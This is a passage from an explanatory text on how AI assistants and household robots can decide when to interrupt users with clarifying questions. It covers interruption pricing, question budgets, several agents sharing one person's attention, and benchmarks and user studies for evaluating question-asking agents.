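expected price = Σ P(situation) × price in that situation

Suppose the owner would pay 5 cents to avoid the mug question while she is writing and half a cent while she is resting. A mug in the right place is worth 10 cents to her, so one point is one cent. If the robot estimates a 40% chance that she is writing, the expected price of asking is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 2.3 points. That is more than the 2 points gained by asking, so the robot should wait until the chance that she is writing falls below one in three.

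To estimate such probabilities, Horvitz and Apacible filmed office workers from behind, then had them watch the film and mark when the cost of an interruption would have been high, medium or low. A program learned to predict these marks from the workers' computer activity, calendars, and sound and video of the office. With five hours of data from each person, it chose the right level 73% of the time for one worker and 64% for another, compared with 53% and 37% for always guessing that worker's most common level.

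These figures probably overstate the program's performance. The researchers trained it on two-second pieces of the recording and tested it on other pieces picked at random from the same sessions. A test piece therefore often came seconds after a training piece, when the worker was doing the same thing.

Each worker's model predicted the other worker's level correctly 32% and 28% of the time, worse than always guessing the most common level for the worker being predicted. A model built from three people's data was right 55% and 66% of the time. A designer can therefore start a new user on a model built from several people's data, rather than on a model of the designer, and replace it as the user's own data arrives.

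Horvitz and colleagues replaced the filming with a small window that appeared from time to time, with the sound of a strummed harp, and asked the user to click "Busy" or "Not Busy". Four people used it for several weeks. Models trained on their clicks predicted them with accuracies between 70% and 87%, though the paper doesn't report how accurate it would have been to guess the same answer every time. One user put the cost of an interruption at a dollar when busy and nothing when free. The windows were themselves interruptions, and the participants found them "somewhat annoying".

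### A field test with prices in dollars

Kapoor and Horvitz (2008), in *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models*, used the price of a question to decide when to show that same window. They installed one of four versions on each participant's computer for two weeks and analysed data from 37 participants, all Microsoft employees. The first version asked at random times, and the second asked whenever it estimated a 25% to 75% chance that the person was busy.

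The third version compared the value of a question with its price. The researchers priced a question at $2 if the person was busy and $1 if the person was free. Mistaking a busy person for a free one also cost $2, and the opposite mistake cost $1. A question to a busy person was therefore worthwhile only if the answer would save more than $2 in mistakes. The fourth version used the same prices, and could also set aside old answers that no longer seemed to fit the person's situation and bring them back later.

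| Rule for asking | Questions per day | Total in two weeks | Accuracy of predictions | Annoyance (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 21.4 | 256 | 66% | 7.4 |
| When unsure | 19.7 | 208 | 63% | 6.4 |
| When the value exceeded the price | 16.2 | 169 | 71% | 6.2 |
| The same, setting aside old answers | 4.7 | 36 | 70% | 4.9 |

The last version asked about a seventh as many questions as the random one over the two weeks and predicted at least as well. It was the only version that asked reliably fewer questions than the others. The third version used the same prices, but its advantage over random asking could be due to chance. Putting a price on questions was therefore not enough by itself to make the system reliably ask fewer of them. How it used the answers it already had seems to have mattered more.

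Every version also showed two windows an hour at random times so that the researchers could test its predictions. Participants couldn't tell these windows from the others, so their annoyance ratings cover both kinds. This probably narrowed the differences in annoyance between versions. The difference between the last version and the other three was only just significant.

The averages also imply that the last version almost stopped asking, since its ten users together received about one question in the second week. Its predictions held up, but two weeks is too short to show whether a system that rarely asks would detect a change in someone's working habits.

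The researchers chose the dollar amounts themselves and used the same amounts for everyone. The study doesn't show whether getting prices from each person would have worked better.

### When the price or the belief is wrong

Every number in the rule is an estimate. The table shows the loss from some mistakes for the mug question, with a true price of 1.5 unless a row lists a different one. The last column repeats the calculation for a medicine bottle worth 100 points.

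| What the robot assumes | What is true | What it does with the mug | Points lost, mug | Points lost, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is right 70% of the time | 90% | Asks needlessly | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A is right 95% of the time | 70% | Stays silent | 0.5 | 18.5 |
| Her answers are 90% accurate | 70% | Asks needlessly | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Her answers are 70% accurate | 90% | Stays silent | 0.5 | 18.5 |
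| The price is 1.5 | 2.5 | Asks needlessly | 0.5 | 0 |
| The price is 2.5 | 1.5 | Stays silent | 0.5 | 0 |

A wrong price changes the robot's decision only when the gain from asking lies between the assumed price and the true one, so the loss on any one decision is never more than the error in the price. For the medicine bottle, the gain of 20 points is far above both prices, so the error makes no difference. A designer can therefore start with a rough price and correct it later, as long as the assistant doesn't ask so often that small losses add up.

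Overconfidence does much more harm when the stakes are high. A robot that wrongly gives 95% probability to its guess about where the medicine bottle goes won't ask, and it loses most of what the question would have gained. This is a real risk for assistants that get their probabilities from a language model. Dong and colleagues found that their models' confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well for animals but less well for medical diagnoses, where the stakes are higher. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant has a similar problem because it considers only five meanings. If all five would lead to the same reply, it calculates that a question is worthless, even if the user means something else.

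When the stakes are high, a designer should therefore focus on checking the assistant's confidence, for example by comparing it with how often the assistant is right. For small, frequent decisions, such as those about mugs, the designer should focus more on estimating how much a question burdens the user.

The replies can reveal some of these errors. If cupboard A is right 70% of the time and the owner's answers are 90% accurate, she should say "B" to about 34% of the robot's questions. If she says it to only 18%, the robot's first choice is probably right about 90% of the time, and the questions are wasting her time. A robot that doesn't ask gets no replies, so it has to learn from the mugs she moves afterwards, or ask a few questions even when it calculates that they aren't worth asking.

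## Budgets and prices when questions add up

The mug robot subtracts 1.5 points for each question, no matter how many it has already asked that day. A robot that does this will ask ten questions if each is worth even slightly more than 1.5 points. But people get worse at answering as questions accumulate. The testers in Anthropic's study refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, and the office workers whom Rosenthal and Veloso surveyed were less willing to help a robot that had already asked often that week.

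### Four questions in one evening

Suppose the robot has four questions to ask while its owner writes her letter, worth 3, 2, 1.2 and 0.9 points. At a flat price of 0.5 points per question, it asks all four and calculates a gain of 7.1 − 2 = 5.1 points. Now suppose each question actually costs her 0.5 points more than the one before, so the *n*th costs 0.5 × *n*.

| Questions asked | Total value | Total real cost | Net gain |
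|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 2.1 |

The robot should stop after two questions. The flat price takes it to four, which leaves a net gain of 2.1 instead of 3.5.

Raising the flat price to 1.5 points would make the robot ask the right two questions this evening. But on an evening with only one question, worth 1.2 points with a true cost of 0.5, the robot would stay silent and miss a net gain of 0.7. A flat price can be right only for sessions of about the length the designer had in mind.

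A designer can instead charge a price that rises with each question, or set an interruption budget, a fixed cap on questions. With a budget of two, the robot also gains 3.5 points. But both results assume that the most valuable questions come up first. The next table shows what happens if they come up last and the robot has to decide whether to ask each one without knowing what will follow.

| Rule | Net gain, most valuable first | Net gain, least valuable first |
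|---|---|---|
| Flat price of 0.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Price of 0.5 × *n* | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Budget of two questions | 3.5 | 0.6 |

The budget does worst because the robot spends it on the questions worth 0.9 and 1.2. The rising price does no better than the flat one, because each question in turn is worth a little more than its price. The robot overlooks that asking now raises the price of every later question. If two better questions are still to come, the question worth 0.9 has a price of 0.5 and adds 0.5 to the price of each of the others, for a total of 1.5. A robot that expects important questions later should therefore ask fewer early in the evening.

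A rising price, like the rule for a single question, requires an estimate of what each answer is worth. It also requires knowing how fast the cost rises with repeated questions and how fast it falls when the owner is left alone. If the robot overestimates the value of its questions, the price may rise too slowly to stop it from asking. A budget requires only a counter and a definition of what counts as a question, and the owner can understand it and set it herself. It fails when the number doesn't suit the task. For example, a robot limited to two questions might use both on cutlery and be unable to ask about a medicine bottle.

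A robot can use both a rising price to decide which questions to ask and a cap to limit the damage if its estimates are wrong. Questions about actions that can't be undone should get through even after the robot reaches the cap.

### A price learned from people's ratings

In *To Ask or Not To Ask*, Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) estimated how the burden of a question depends on earlier ones, for a robot that feeds people who can't feed themselves. The robot has to pick up food it may not have seen before, and it can ask the person how. To measure the burden, they had 106 people do sums or transcribe video while a "robot" questioned them every minute or two. Fourteen had limited mobility, and three were occupational therapists simulating such limits. Some questions were multiple choice, and others asked people to draw a box around a piece of food or explain why the robot had failed.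 Participants rated their workload after each question.

The researchers used these ratings to fit a formula that predicts workload by adding up the effects of recent questions. Each effect depends on the question's type and difficulty, how long ago it was asked, and what else the person was doing. The predicted workload can therefore fall after a quiet spell, unlike a simple count of questions. The robot asks when its uncertainty about the best way to pick up the food exceeds the predicted workload multiplied by a factor that the designer chooses.

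Nineteen people, one of them with multiple sclerosis, then tried the robot with banana, carrot and melon. It succeeded 26% more often than a robot that never asked, and the change in people's workload was 47% smaller than with a robot that always asked. Banerjee and colleagues didn't compare it with a fixed penalty per question or a cap on questions in this group, so the study doesn't show how much accounting for past questions helps.

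Their simulations show how sensitive such a rule is to the penalty for asking. When they fitted the formula to people without mobility limits, the robot asked about 80% of the time and its average success was 0.48. When they fitted it to the people with limited mobility and the therapists, the robot asked only 8% of the time and averaged 0.35, the same as never asking, while always asking averaged 0.64. The two groups' average workload ratings were much closer, at 0.36 and 0.40. Designers should check that a modest difference in ratings doesn't keep the robot from asking the people it was built for.

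*Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey of notification research, also concludes from a study of mobile phone users that systems should estimate the cost of interruption separately for each person. A budget that the owner can change is a crude way to do this.

### Budgets of one to three questions

The largest test of interruption budgets comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose cost for a question includes surcharges for being hard to read and for being avoidable. They calculate a session's user-attention cost as:

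cost = Σ [1 + (1 − *r*/20) + (1 − *v*/10)]

The sum runs over the questions in the session. A language model rates how readable each question is (*r*, from 0 to 20) and how valuable its answer should be (*v*, from 0 to 10), without seeing the reply. To get a high value, a question must ask for something the task needs, that isn't in the conversation, that the agent can't look up, and that the user can supply. A fairly clear and useful question with *r* = 16 and *v* = 8 adds 1.4 units to the sum. A perfectly clear question that the user has already answered, with *r* = 20 and *v* = 0, adds 2.

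The 75% agreement between this cost and people's judgments of effort came almost entirely from the amount it adds for avoidable questions. Ranking the conversations by question value alone agreed with the two annotators 74% of the time, while ranking them by reading effort alone agreed only 57% of the time (chance is 50%). However, the questions within a pair differed little in readability, so the study could easily have missed an effect of reading effort.

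Zhang and colleagues tested eight language models on customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company, and on online shopping. Another model played the customer and gave details only when asked. The agent's instructions stated its budget, and once that ran out, the program refused further optional questions and told the agent to carry on. The table gives averages over all models and tasks. The costs for one and two questions follow from the reported savings.

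| Questions allowed | Task reward (0 to 100) | Attention cost (units) | Share of reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept | Extra reward per extra unit, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4 | 0 | 72% | 0% | |
| One | 42.3 | 1.19 | 86% | 49% | 5.8 |
| Two | 45.4 | 2.13 | 92% | 71% | 3.3 |
| Three | 46.6 | 2.84 | 94% | 80% | 1.7 |
| No limit | 49.4 | 4.42 | 100% | 100% | 1.8 |

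Budgets of one, two and three questions reduced the demand on people's attention by 73%, 52% and 36% and kept 86% to 94% of the reward. But an agent that asked nothing kept 72%, so the one-question budget, at 86%, gave up half of the reward that asking could add.

The saving in attention cost also depends on what counts as a question. In each session, agents sent another three or four requests required by the companies' rules, such as checking the customer's identity. If each of these counted as one unit, the savings would fall to 38%, 27% and 17%. The budget counted messages, which contained about two questions each on average. On the shopping task, agents with a budget of three had a 10% higher attention cost than agents with no limit. The cap can only reduce asking, so the increase must come from stating the number in the instructions, which some models seem to have treated as a target.

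### The break-even price

Whether a budget is worthwhile depends on how much reward the user would give up to avoid one unit of attention cost. The break-even valuation is the amount at which two policies are equally good for her. For a budget of three questions against no limit, it is:

(49.4 − 46.6) / (4.42 − 2.84) = 2.8 / 1.58 ≈ 1.8 points per unit

A user is better off with the budget only if they would give up more than 1.8 points to avoid a unit. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for each step. Someone who would give up 3 points to avoid a unit should allow two questions, since the second adds 3.3 points per unit and the third only 1.7. Someone who would give up 5 should allow one.

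It's hard to say how many points a unit of attention is worth, but the figures can be converted into the number of questions needed for each additional correct task. Without a limit, agents asked 2.84 questions per session, compared with 1.90 under a budget of three. If the reward is roughly the share of tasks done correctly, those 0.94 extra questions produced 0.028 extra correct tasks per session, or one for every 34 questions. At 20 seconds per answer, customers would spend about 11 minutes for each additional correct task. That is worthwhile for rebooking a family's flights but not for choosing a carton of milk.

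The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. On the phone company's tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 questions and gained 31.9 points over asking nothing, while GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 and gained 5.5 points. With 3 points deducted per unit of attention, the three models that gained most per unit did best with two or three questions, and the other five with one. A designer should therefore set the budget again after changing the model.

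Zhang and colleagues give the fifth question the same attention cost as the first unless it is harder to read or easier to avoid. Their simulated customers don't tire of questions either, so if real customers do, the later rows of the table overstate the value of extra questions. The results also depend on how the simulated customer behaves. When instructions made the customer more forthcoming, GPT-6 Astra's attention cost without a limit fell by almost half, so a budget had less to save.

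### Choosing which questions to spend the budget on

Zhang and colleagues also tried two ways of screening questions. One was a gate that let a question through only if its estimated value of information exceeded a threshold. In customer service, the gate raised the attention cost slightly, by 4%, and lowered the reward by 2 points.

This is weak evidence against the value-of-information rule. The gate measured how much more certain the agent expected to become about the user's needs, not how much better it expected to do, so it was closer to the information-gain measure, which ignores the stakes. In a sample of its decisions, 82% of the best questions passed the threshold. In customer service, if the gate rejected an agent's question twice, the program delivered the next version anyway. Stricter gates reduced asking, but agents with an ordinary budget earned 3 to 4 points more reward at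 the same attention cost. Zhang and colleagues note that they tested their own version of the rule, not the original by Dong and colleagues.

The other method, memory-guided review, worked better. Before each optional question, the same language model checks a record of everything the user has said and a summary of what the agent has found out. It then approves the question, replaces it with a clearer one, or blocks it if the answer is already known or the agent can look it up. Compared with the same budget without review, this cut attention cost by another 13% and reward by 0.8 points. It removed 20% of the questions the judge had rated least valuable and 5% of those rated most valuable.

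Keeping a record of earlier answers matters more than having a model review the questions. Without the record, review lowered the reward at equal cost and removed useful questions as well as useless ones. On the phone company's tasks, GPT-6 Astra's repeated questions about the customer's phone line fell from 36% to 18% when the reviewing model could see more of the recent conversation, and to 1% when it had the stored answers.

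Review can also block questions that the agent needs to ask. On the shopping task, it often treated the options on a product page as the shopper's preferences. About 95% of the questions it blocked there were about something only the shopper knew, such as which of the listed waist sizes she wore. A kitchen robot would make the same mistake if it saw mugs in two cupboards and assumed it knew where the owner wanted them. A stricter rule that required evidence for every block raised the reward by 5.2 points on three models. The same rule seemed to hurt the shop's customer service during development, so Zhang and colleagues used it only for shopping.

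### Questions that pay off in later sessions

An assistant with a question budget for each session may skip questions whose answers would be useful for months. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that book travel, shop and schedule meetings for the same person. In one example, asking about a seat preference costs 0.15 and knowing it adds 0.05 to each task that uses it, so the question is worth asking only if the agent expects to use the answer more than three times.

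One agent values each question by how often it expects to reuse the answer, then subtracts the effort of answering and a penalty for disclosing personal information. It asks the most valuable questions that fit the session's budget and keeps the others for later. In a simulated benchmark of 20 tasks per user, about a third of the preferences worth asking about were worth it only because the answers could be reused. The agent acquired 80% of these, compared with 5% for a rule that valued answers only for the current task.

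Asking about every unknown preference did worse than asking about none. Unlike real people's preferences, the simulated users' never changed, and the benchmark calculated the exact value of each answer.

### Several agents and one person

Separate budgets don't protect a person who has several assistants. Suppose three assistants each have one question worth 2 points and one worth 1.2, and each assumes that its own *n*th question costs the person 0.5 × *n* points. Each asks both, so the person gets six questions. If the person's real cost follows the same formula but counts questions from all three assistants, the six questions are worth 9.6 points and cost 10.5. If the assistants shared one counter and put their best questions first, they would ask only the three worth 2 points, for a net gain of 3.

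Roboticists have long measured how much of a person's attention each robot uses. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich judge a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, roughly how long it can work without attention. If an agent needs one minute of answers after every nine minutes of work, it takes a tenth of a person's time, and ten such agents take all of it. In *A user modeling approach for reasoning about interaction sensitive to bother*, Cohen, Jung and colleagues extended a model of bothering a user from one agent to several, using hospital emergency rooms as their example. Their agents consider both whether to ask questions and whether to pass a decision to another agent.

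Wang, Liu and Wang apply their model of searching, working and asking to several agents that share one person to answer their questions. In each period, an agent can search or work but not both, and the person, who is available only some of the time, answers at most one question. The aim is to keep the total cost of delay, searches, notifications and answers low.

Charging separately for notifying the person and for delay affects how long an agent should search before asking. In one of their examples, the answer is in the records with 60% probability, and a search finds it half the time if it is there. The next search has a 30% chance of success at first, 21% after one failure and 14% after two. If notifying the person costs at most 1.5 times as much as one period of delay, an agent with nothing else to do should ask at once. If it costs 3 times as much, the agent should ask after one failed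 search, and if it costs 8 times as much, after three.

### Asking sooner when there is other work

One of Wang, Liu and Wang's examples shows how much an agent gains by asking sooner when it has other work left. Suppose delay, a notification and an answer cost 1 each, and a search costs 0.1. The person is available half the time. There is a 50% chance that the fact the agent needs is in the records, and one search shows whether it is there. The table gives the expected total cost of each choice.

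| Situation | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| No other work left | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work left | 3.60 | 3.55 |
| One period of other work left, and no searching after asking | 3.60 | 4.00 |

If the agent has no other work, it loses nothing by searching during the period. If it has other work, searching delays that work, but waiting for an answer doesn't.

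The last row shows the benefit of being able to withdraw a question. In the first two rows, an agent that has asked can keep searching whenever the person is away, and can withdraw the question if it finds the answer. If it could not withdraw the question, asking early would cost 4.00 and the agent would search first.

Asking at once lowers the total cost by only 0.05, and the person bears more of it. The agent notifies her every time instead of half the time, and she answers in 75% of cases instead of 50%. Her share of the cost rises from 1.00 to 1.75, while the task finishes sooner. The total is lower only because the model treats her attention and the task's delay as interchangeable. A designer who thinks people's attention matters more than delay should raise the charges for notifications and answers, which will make the agent search first again.

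### Which question she should answer first

Wang, Liu and Wang prove that when several questions are waiting, no method of scoring each one by its own urgency and letting the person start with the highest is always best. Their example has three tasks and a person who is always available. The penalty for each period of delay is 4 for task A, 1 for task B and 0.5 for task C. The probability that the missing fact is in the records is 75% for A, 10% for B and zero for C.

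| Tasks waiting | Total cost if she answers A first | Total cost if she answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.14 |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 |

With only A and B, she should answer A, the urgent question, first. When C is added, she should answer B first, although nothing about A or B has changed. Only she can settle C, and if she starts with A, both B and C will probably have to wait. If she starts with B, A will probably be resolved without her in the meantime, leaving her free for C.

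Calculating the best plan for every combination of tasks quickly becomes impractical, so Wang, Liu and Wang calculate a price for each pair of tasks. The price is how much more the two tasks cost when they share one person than when each has a person to itself. Suppose two agents are stuck, with delay costs of 4 and 1 per period, and the person is available half the time. The less urgent agent waits two extra periods on average, so the pair's price is 2. Adding the prices of all pairs to the cost of each task alone gives an estimate of the group's total cost. In each period, the pairwise policy chooses the searches, work and questions with the lowest estimated total.

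In 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, the policy's cost was 0.07% above that of the best possible plan on average and 1.87% above it in the worst case. It was 18% lower than the cost of always asking, and 29% lower than the cost of searching once and then asking. Most of that gain came from planning ahead. Even a version that planned for each agent separately was only 1.24% above the best plan on average, although it was 21% above in the worst case. Planning for the agents together mattered more in larger groups. With 48 tasks, the pairwise policy's cost was 12% lower than that of the version that planned separately.

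Wang, Liu and Wang also had a language model carry out purchasing tasks, with a script playing the manager. The pairwise policy had the lowest average cost, or tied for the lowest, in all four settings. Its largest advantage over planning for each agent separately was 11%, in the setting where the manager was seldom available and searching was expensive. That figure is an average over ten groups of tasks, and the results varied widely between groups. When the manager was always available and searching was expensive, the two policies cost the same.

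The evidence for budgets and for the pairwise policy therefore comes mainly from simulation. In Wang, Liu and Wang's model, the person never tires, so answering the hundredth question burdens her no more than answering the first. The policy also requires an estimate of how often she is available. When the researchers set that estimate too low, the policy did slightly worse than planning for each agent separately. They point out that people often check in for a while and answer several questions at once. An owner who does that every evening may need only a single list of questions from all her assistants, with those that only she can answer at the top.

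## Testing an assistant that asks questions

A designer who has decided how heavily to weigh an interruption, when to ask and how to word the question still has to find out how people respond. Tests with people are slow, and a bad early version can make them less willing to try later ones, so it makes sense to first remove the faults that quicker tests can find.

| Stage | Costs it can detect | Costs it misses |
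|---|---|---|
| Replay of past tasks with known answers | Wrong guesses, needless questions, wasted work | Everything the person feels or does |
| Simulated users | Unclear questions, extra rounds of conversation | Fatigue, resentment and leaving, unless someone programs them in |
| Controlled user study | Time to answer, lost place in the primary task, annoyance, careless answers | Changes over weeks |
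| Records from deployment | Skipped questions, disabled questions, people who leave | Causes, and mistakes that nobody noticed |

### Seven measures

| Measure | Formula | First stage that can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the action | Answered questions after which the assistant did something other than it had planned ÷ answered questions | Replay |
| Answer already available | Questions the assistant could have answered by looking ÷ questions asked | Replay |
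| Preventable harmful guesses | Wrong guesses that did more harm than a question would have, and that the person could have corrected ÷ tasks | Replay |
| Time to answer | Median of (time of reply − time the question appeared) | User study |
| Skipped | Questions with no reply before the deadline ÷ questions asked | User study |
| Return to the primary task | Resumption lag − the person's usual gap between actions | User study |
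| Abandonment by week *w* | 1 − (people still using the assistant in week *w* ÷ people who started) | Deployment |

For the first measure, the assistant has to record, before it asks, what it would do without an answer. In the earlier example, the mug robot plans to use cupboard A and its owner says "B" to 34 questions in 100, so 34% of her answers change what it does. A share near zero means the questions interrupt her for nothing. With only two cupboards, a share well above 50% means the robot's plans are worse than choosing at random. A changed action isn't always a better one, though. In 7 of those 34 cases, the mug belonged in A and her reply was wrong.

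Time to answer can also mislead. If the owner starts skipping the hard questions, the median response time for the questions she answers will fall, and the robot will seem to have become easier to deal with. Counting each skipped question as slower than any reply avoids this, as long as she skips fewer than half of the questions.

### When success rate and question count mislead

An assistant can complete more tasks and ask fewer questions yet leave its owner worse off, so those two measures aren't enough to judge it by. The table compares two invented versions of the household robot over 100 jobs. The owner loses 20 seconds to a misplaced mug and 200 to a misplaced medicine bottle, the same ratio as the earlier stakes of 10 and 100 points.

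| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs done correctly | 80 | 84 |
| Questions asked | 40 | 30 |
| How it asks | "A or B?", after she finishes writing | A paragraph of explanation, mid-sentence |
| Her time per question | 7 s | 26 s |
| Her time on questions | 280 s | 780 s |
| Mistakes | 20 mugs | 14 mugs, 2 medicine bottles |
| Her time on mistakes | 400 s | 680 s |
| **Total** | **680 s** | **1,460 s** |

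The new version succeeds more often and asks a quarter fewer questions, but it takes more than twice as much of her time. Measuring how long she takes to answer and how long she takes to return to her primary task would have revealed the longer, badly timed questions. The count of preventable harmful guesses would have looked better, falling from as many as 20 to 2, because a misplaced mug now takes less of her time than a 26-second question. A designer should therefore also add up the harm from wrong guesses, which rose from 400 to 680 seconds.

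The success rate can also be wrong in itself if it counts anything the person accepts as a success. In Zheng and colleagues' chat experiment, people accepted more faulty replies after clarifying questions, which this measure would count as progress.

### Replay with known answers

A robot's log from last month shows which mugs it put away and where its owner finally kept them. The designer can run a new version through the same evenings and supply the recorded answer whenever it asks. Each task needs at least three runs: one in which the robot never gets the answer, one in which it has the answer from the start, and one in which it must decide whether to ask. The share of the possible gain that asking recovered is then:

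(success when it may ask − success without the answer) ÷ (success with the answer − success without it)

A tester could add a run, modeled on the timing experiment by Gulati and colleagues, in which the answer arrives at a fixed point whether or not the agent asks. They also measured the share of actions before the answer arrived that were wasted, meaning that the same agent doesn't take them when it has the full request from the start. This share grew steadily as they delayed the answer. They treat it as an upper limit on wasted work, because an agent that explores in the wrong direction may still learn something useful.

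Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built a public test of this kind that penalises both needless questions and missed ones. They took 150 programming tasks and 150 database queries, and hid, blurred or contradicted three to five necessary facts in each. One query, for example, asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. The agent can put questions to a stand-in for a knowledgeable colleague. A language model checks each question against the list of missing facts and returns either the recorded answer or the words "irrelevant question". The score, called Ask-F1, combines two shares:

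precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions

recall = missing facts uncovered ÷ all missing facts

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that uncovers four of five facts by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. In the table, a task counts as a success if at least one of three runs solved it.

| Task and model | Success with all the facts | Success when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
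|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Programming: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Programming: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
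| Programming: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Programming: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |

The models could do most of the tasks but mostly failed to ask for what they needed. Agents also can't solve this by asking all their questions at the start, because many gaps become apparent only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the description of a database task and couldn't look at the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%.

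On the programming tasks, the model with the worst Ask-F1 had the best success rate. On the paper's accompanying leaderboard, Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved about 20% of tasks, with Ask-F1 scores of 30% and 43%. Success can differ from Ask-F1 because a task fails if even one fact is missing. An agent that uncovers three out of four facts in every task solves none of them, while an agent that uncovers all four in a quarter of the tasks and none in the rest solves a quarter, with a third of the first agent's recall. Claude Opus 4.7 led the leaderboard in June 2026 at 28%, within the margin of error of the next three models.

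The score has gaps that matter to a designer. The precision formula counts repeats of a relevant question as relevant, so an agent could ask about each fact ten times and score 100%. A missing fact that ruins a database counts the same as one that spoils a label. Every task has missing facts, so the benchmark never tests whether an agent can recognise a request that needs no questions.

In a follow-up, *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran the tasks in commercial coding agents and tried stronger instructions, such as telling the agent that it would fail if it didn't ask. OpenAI's Codex went from solving 7% of tasks to 53%, and from asking 0.5 questions per run to 4.7. Claude Code reached 15% at best, up from 3%, and responded more to a rule against inferring answers from existing code. These results alone would support using the strong instruction for Codex, but it might also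 make Codex ask four or five questions about a perfectly clear request, so the replay set should include plenty of clear requests.

Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question and a deduction of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. Its questions and success rate improved, and the skill carried over between programming and databases. If we ignore a final bonus for the facts uncovered, asking a question raises the expected reward whenever the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. This threshold does not depend on what the person is doing.

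### Simulated users

Replay only works for questions that someone anticipated. A simulated user, usually a language model given a description of what the user wants, can respond to any wording and carry on a conversation. This makes it possible to detect questions that are hard to interpret and assistants that ignore the replies to their questions. *ClarEval* (2026) uses a simpler, scripted user to measure how many missing requirements a coding agent recovers and how many turns it needs. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) has a language model play a developer who reveals requirements gradually, inspects the agent's files and asks for revisions. The strongest models solved roughly half as many tasks this way as when they were given the same tasks in full at the start.

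Simulated users are easier for an assistant to deal with than people are. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators talk to the same customer service agent about the same 165 tasks. The simulators gave complete information early, showed little frustration and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, whereas people were more likely to object. The agent succeeded more often with simulators than with people. The best simulator scored 76 out of 100 on an index of similarity to human users, while separate groups of people scored 93 when compared with each other. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found expressions such as "please" and "thank you" in 39% of simulated users' turns and 20% of real people's.

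Zhou and colleagues' participants were paid to play a customer, so they had little reason to leave. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, of whom 793 paid. At three points in a conversation, Chen gave a simulator everything said so far and compared its next message with the customer's. The simulator's messages closely matched those of customers who eventually bought. Among customers who never bought, 25% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. The simulated customers seemed to be considering the offer instead.

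Telling the simulator that it could be impatient or uninterested barely helped. It lost interest more often, but not in the conversations where the real customers did. This evidence is indirect, because refusing a sales pitch differs from tiring of questions and because a language model classified the messages. But it suggests that telling a simulator it can get annoyed won't produce annoyance at the right moments. *ChatChecker* (2025) proposes deliberately uncooperative simulated users, which are useful for testing whether an assistant copes with refusals.

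A designer can also program fatigue into the simulated owner as a rule. Suppose the owner's answers are 95% accurate at first and lose 5 percentage points with every question. If each question carries a penalty of 1.5 points, the mug robot should stop after two, because the third answer would be only 85% accurate and would gain no more than the penalty. A robot that keeps asking fails the test. The test shows whether the robot responds to fatigue, but the designer made up the 5-point drop, and the real figure has to come from people.

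### A controlled study with people

People differ so much that comparing one group with another can hide small effects, which Bailey and Konstan suspected had happened in their own experiment. In a within-subject study, every participant uses every version, so each person is compared with themselves.

A robot that asks more often may also ask at worse moments and in longer sentences. To separate these, a designer can give each factor two settings:

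- frequency: two questions in 20 minutes, or eight;
- timing: at once, or at the next breakpoint;
- wording: "A or B?", or the same choice with some context and the robot's guess.

The eight combinations take 2 hours and 40 minutes per person, which is better spread over two days. Each person gets each setting in half of their sessions, so one study can measure the effects of all three factors. It can also show whether the factors interact, for example whether wording matters more when a question comes at a bad moment. Changing one factor at a time from a basic version would need only four sessions but would not show these interactions.

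With 24 participants, three can follow each of eight orders. The orders should be chosen so that every combination comes equally often in each position and after each of the others. The tasks should rotate too, since pairing each of the robot Simon's rules with one figure made the rules harder to compare. Rotation spreads out the irritation left over from an eight-question session but doesn't remove it, so participants should have a break between sessions.

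The extra questions in the frequent condition also need to be as useful as the others. If a robot asks its best two questions and then six worse ones, people will seem to dislike frequent questions when they may dislike pointless ones. To avoid this, the designer can draw all the questions at random from one list.

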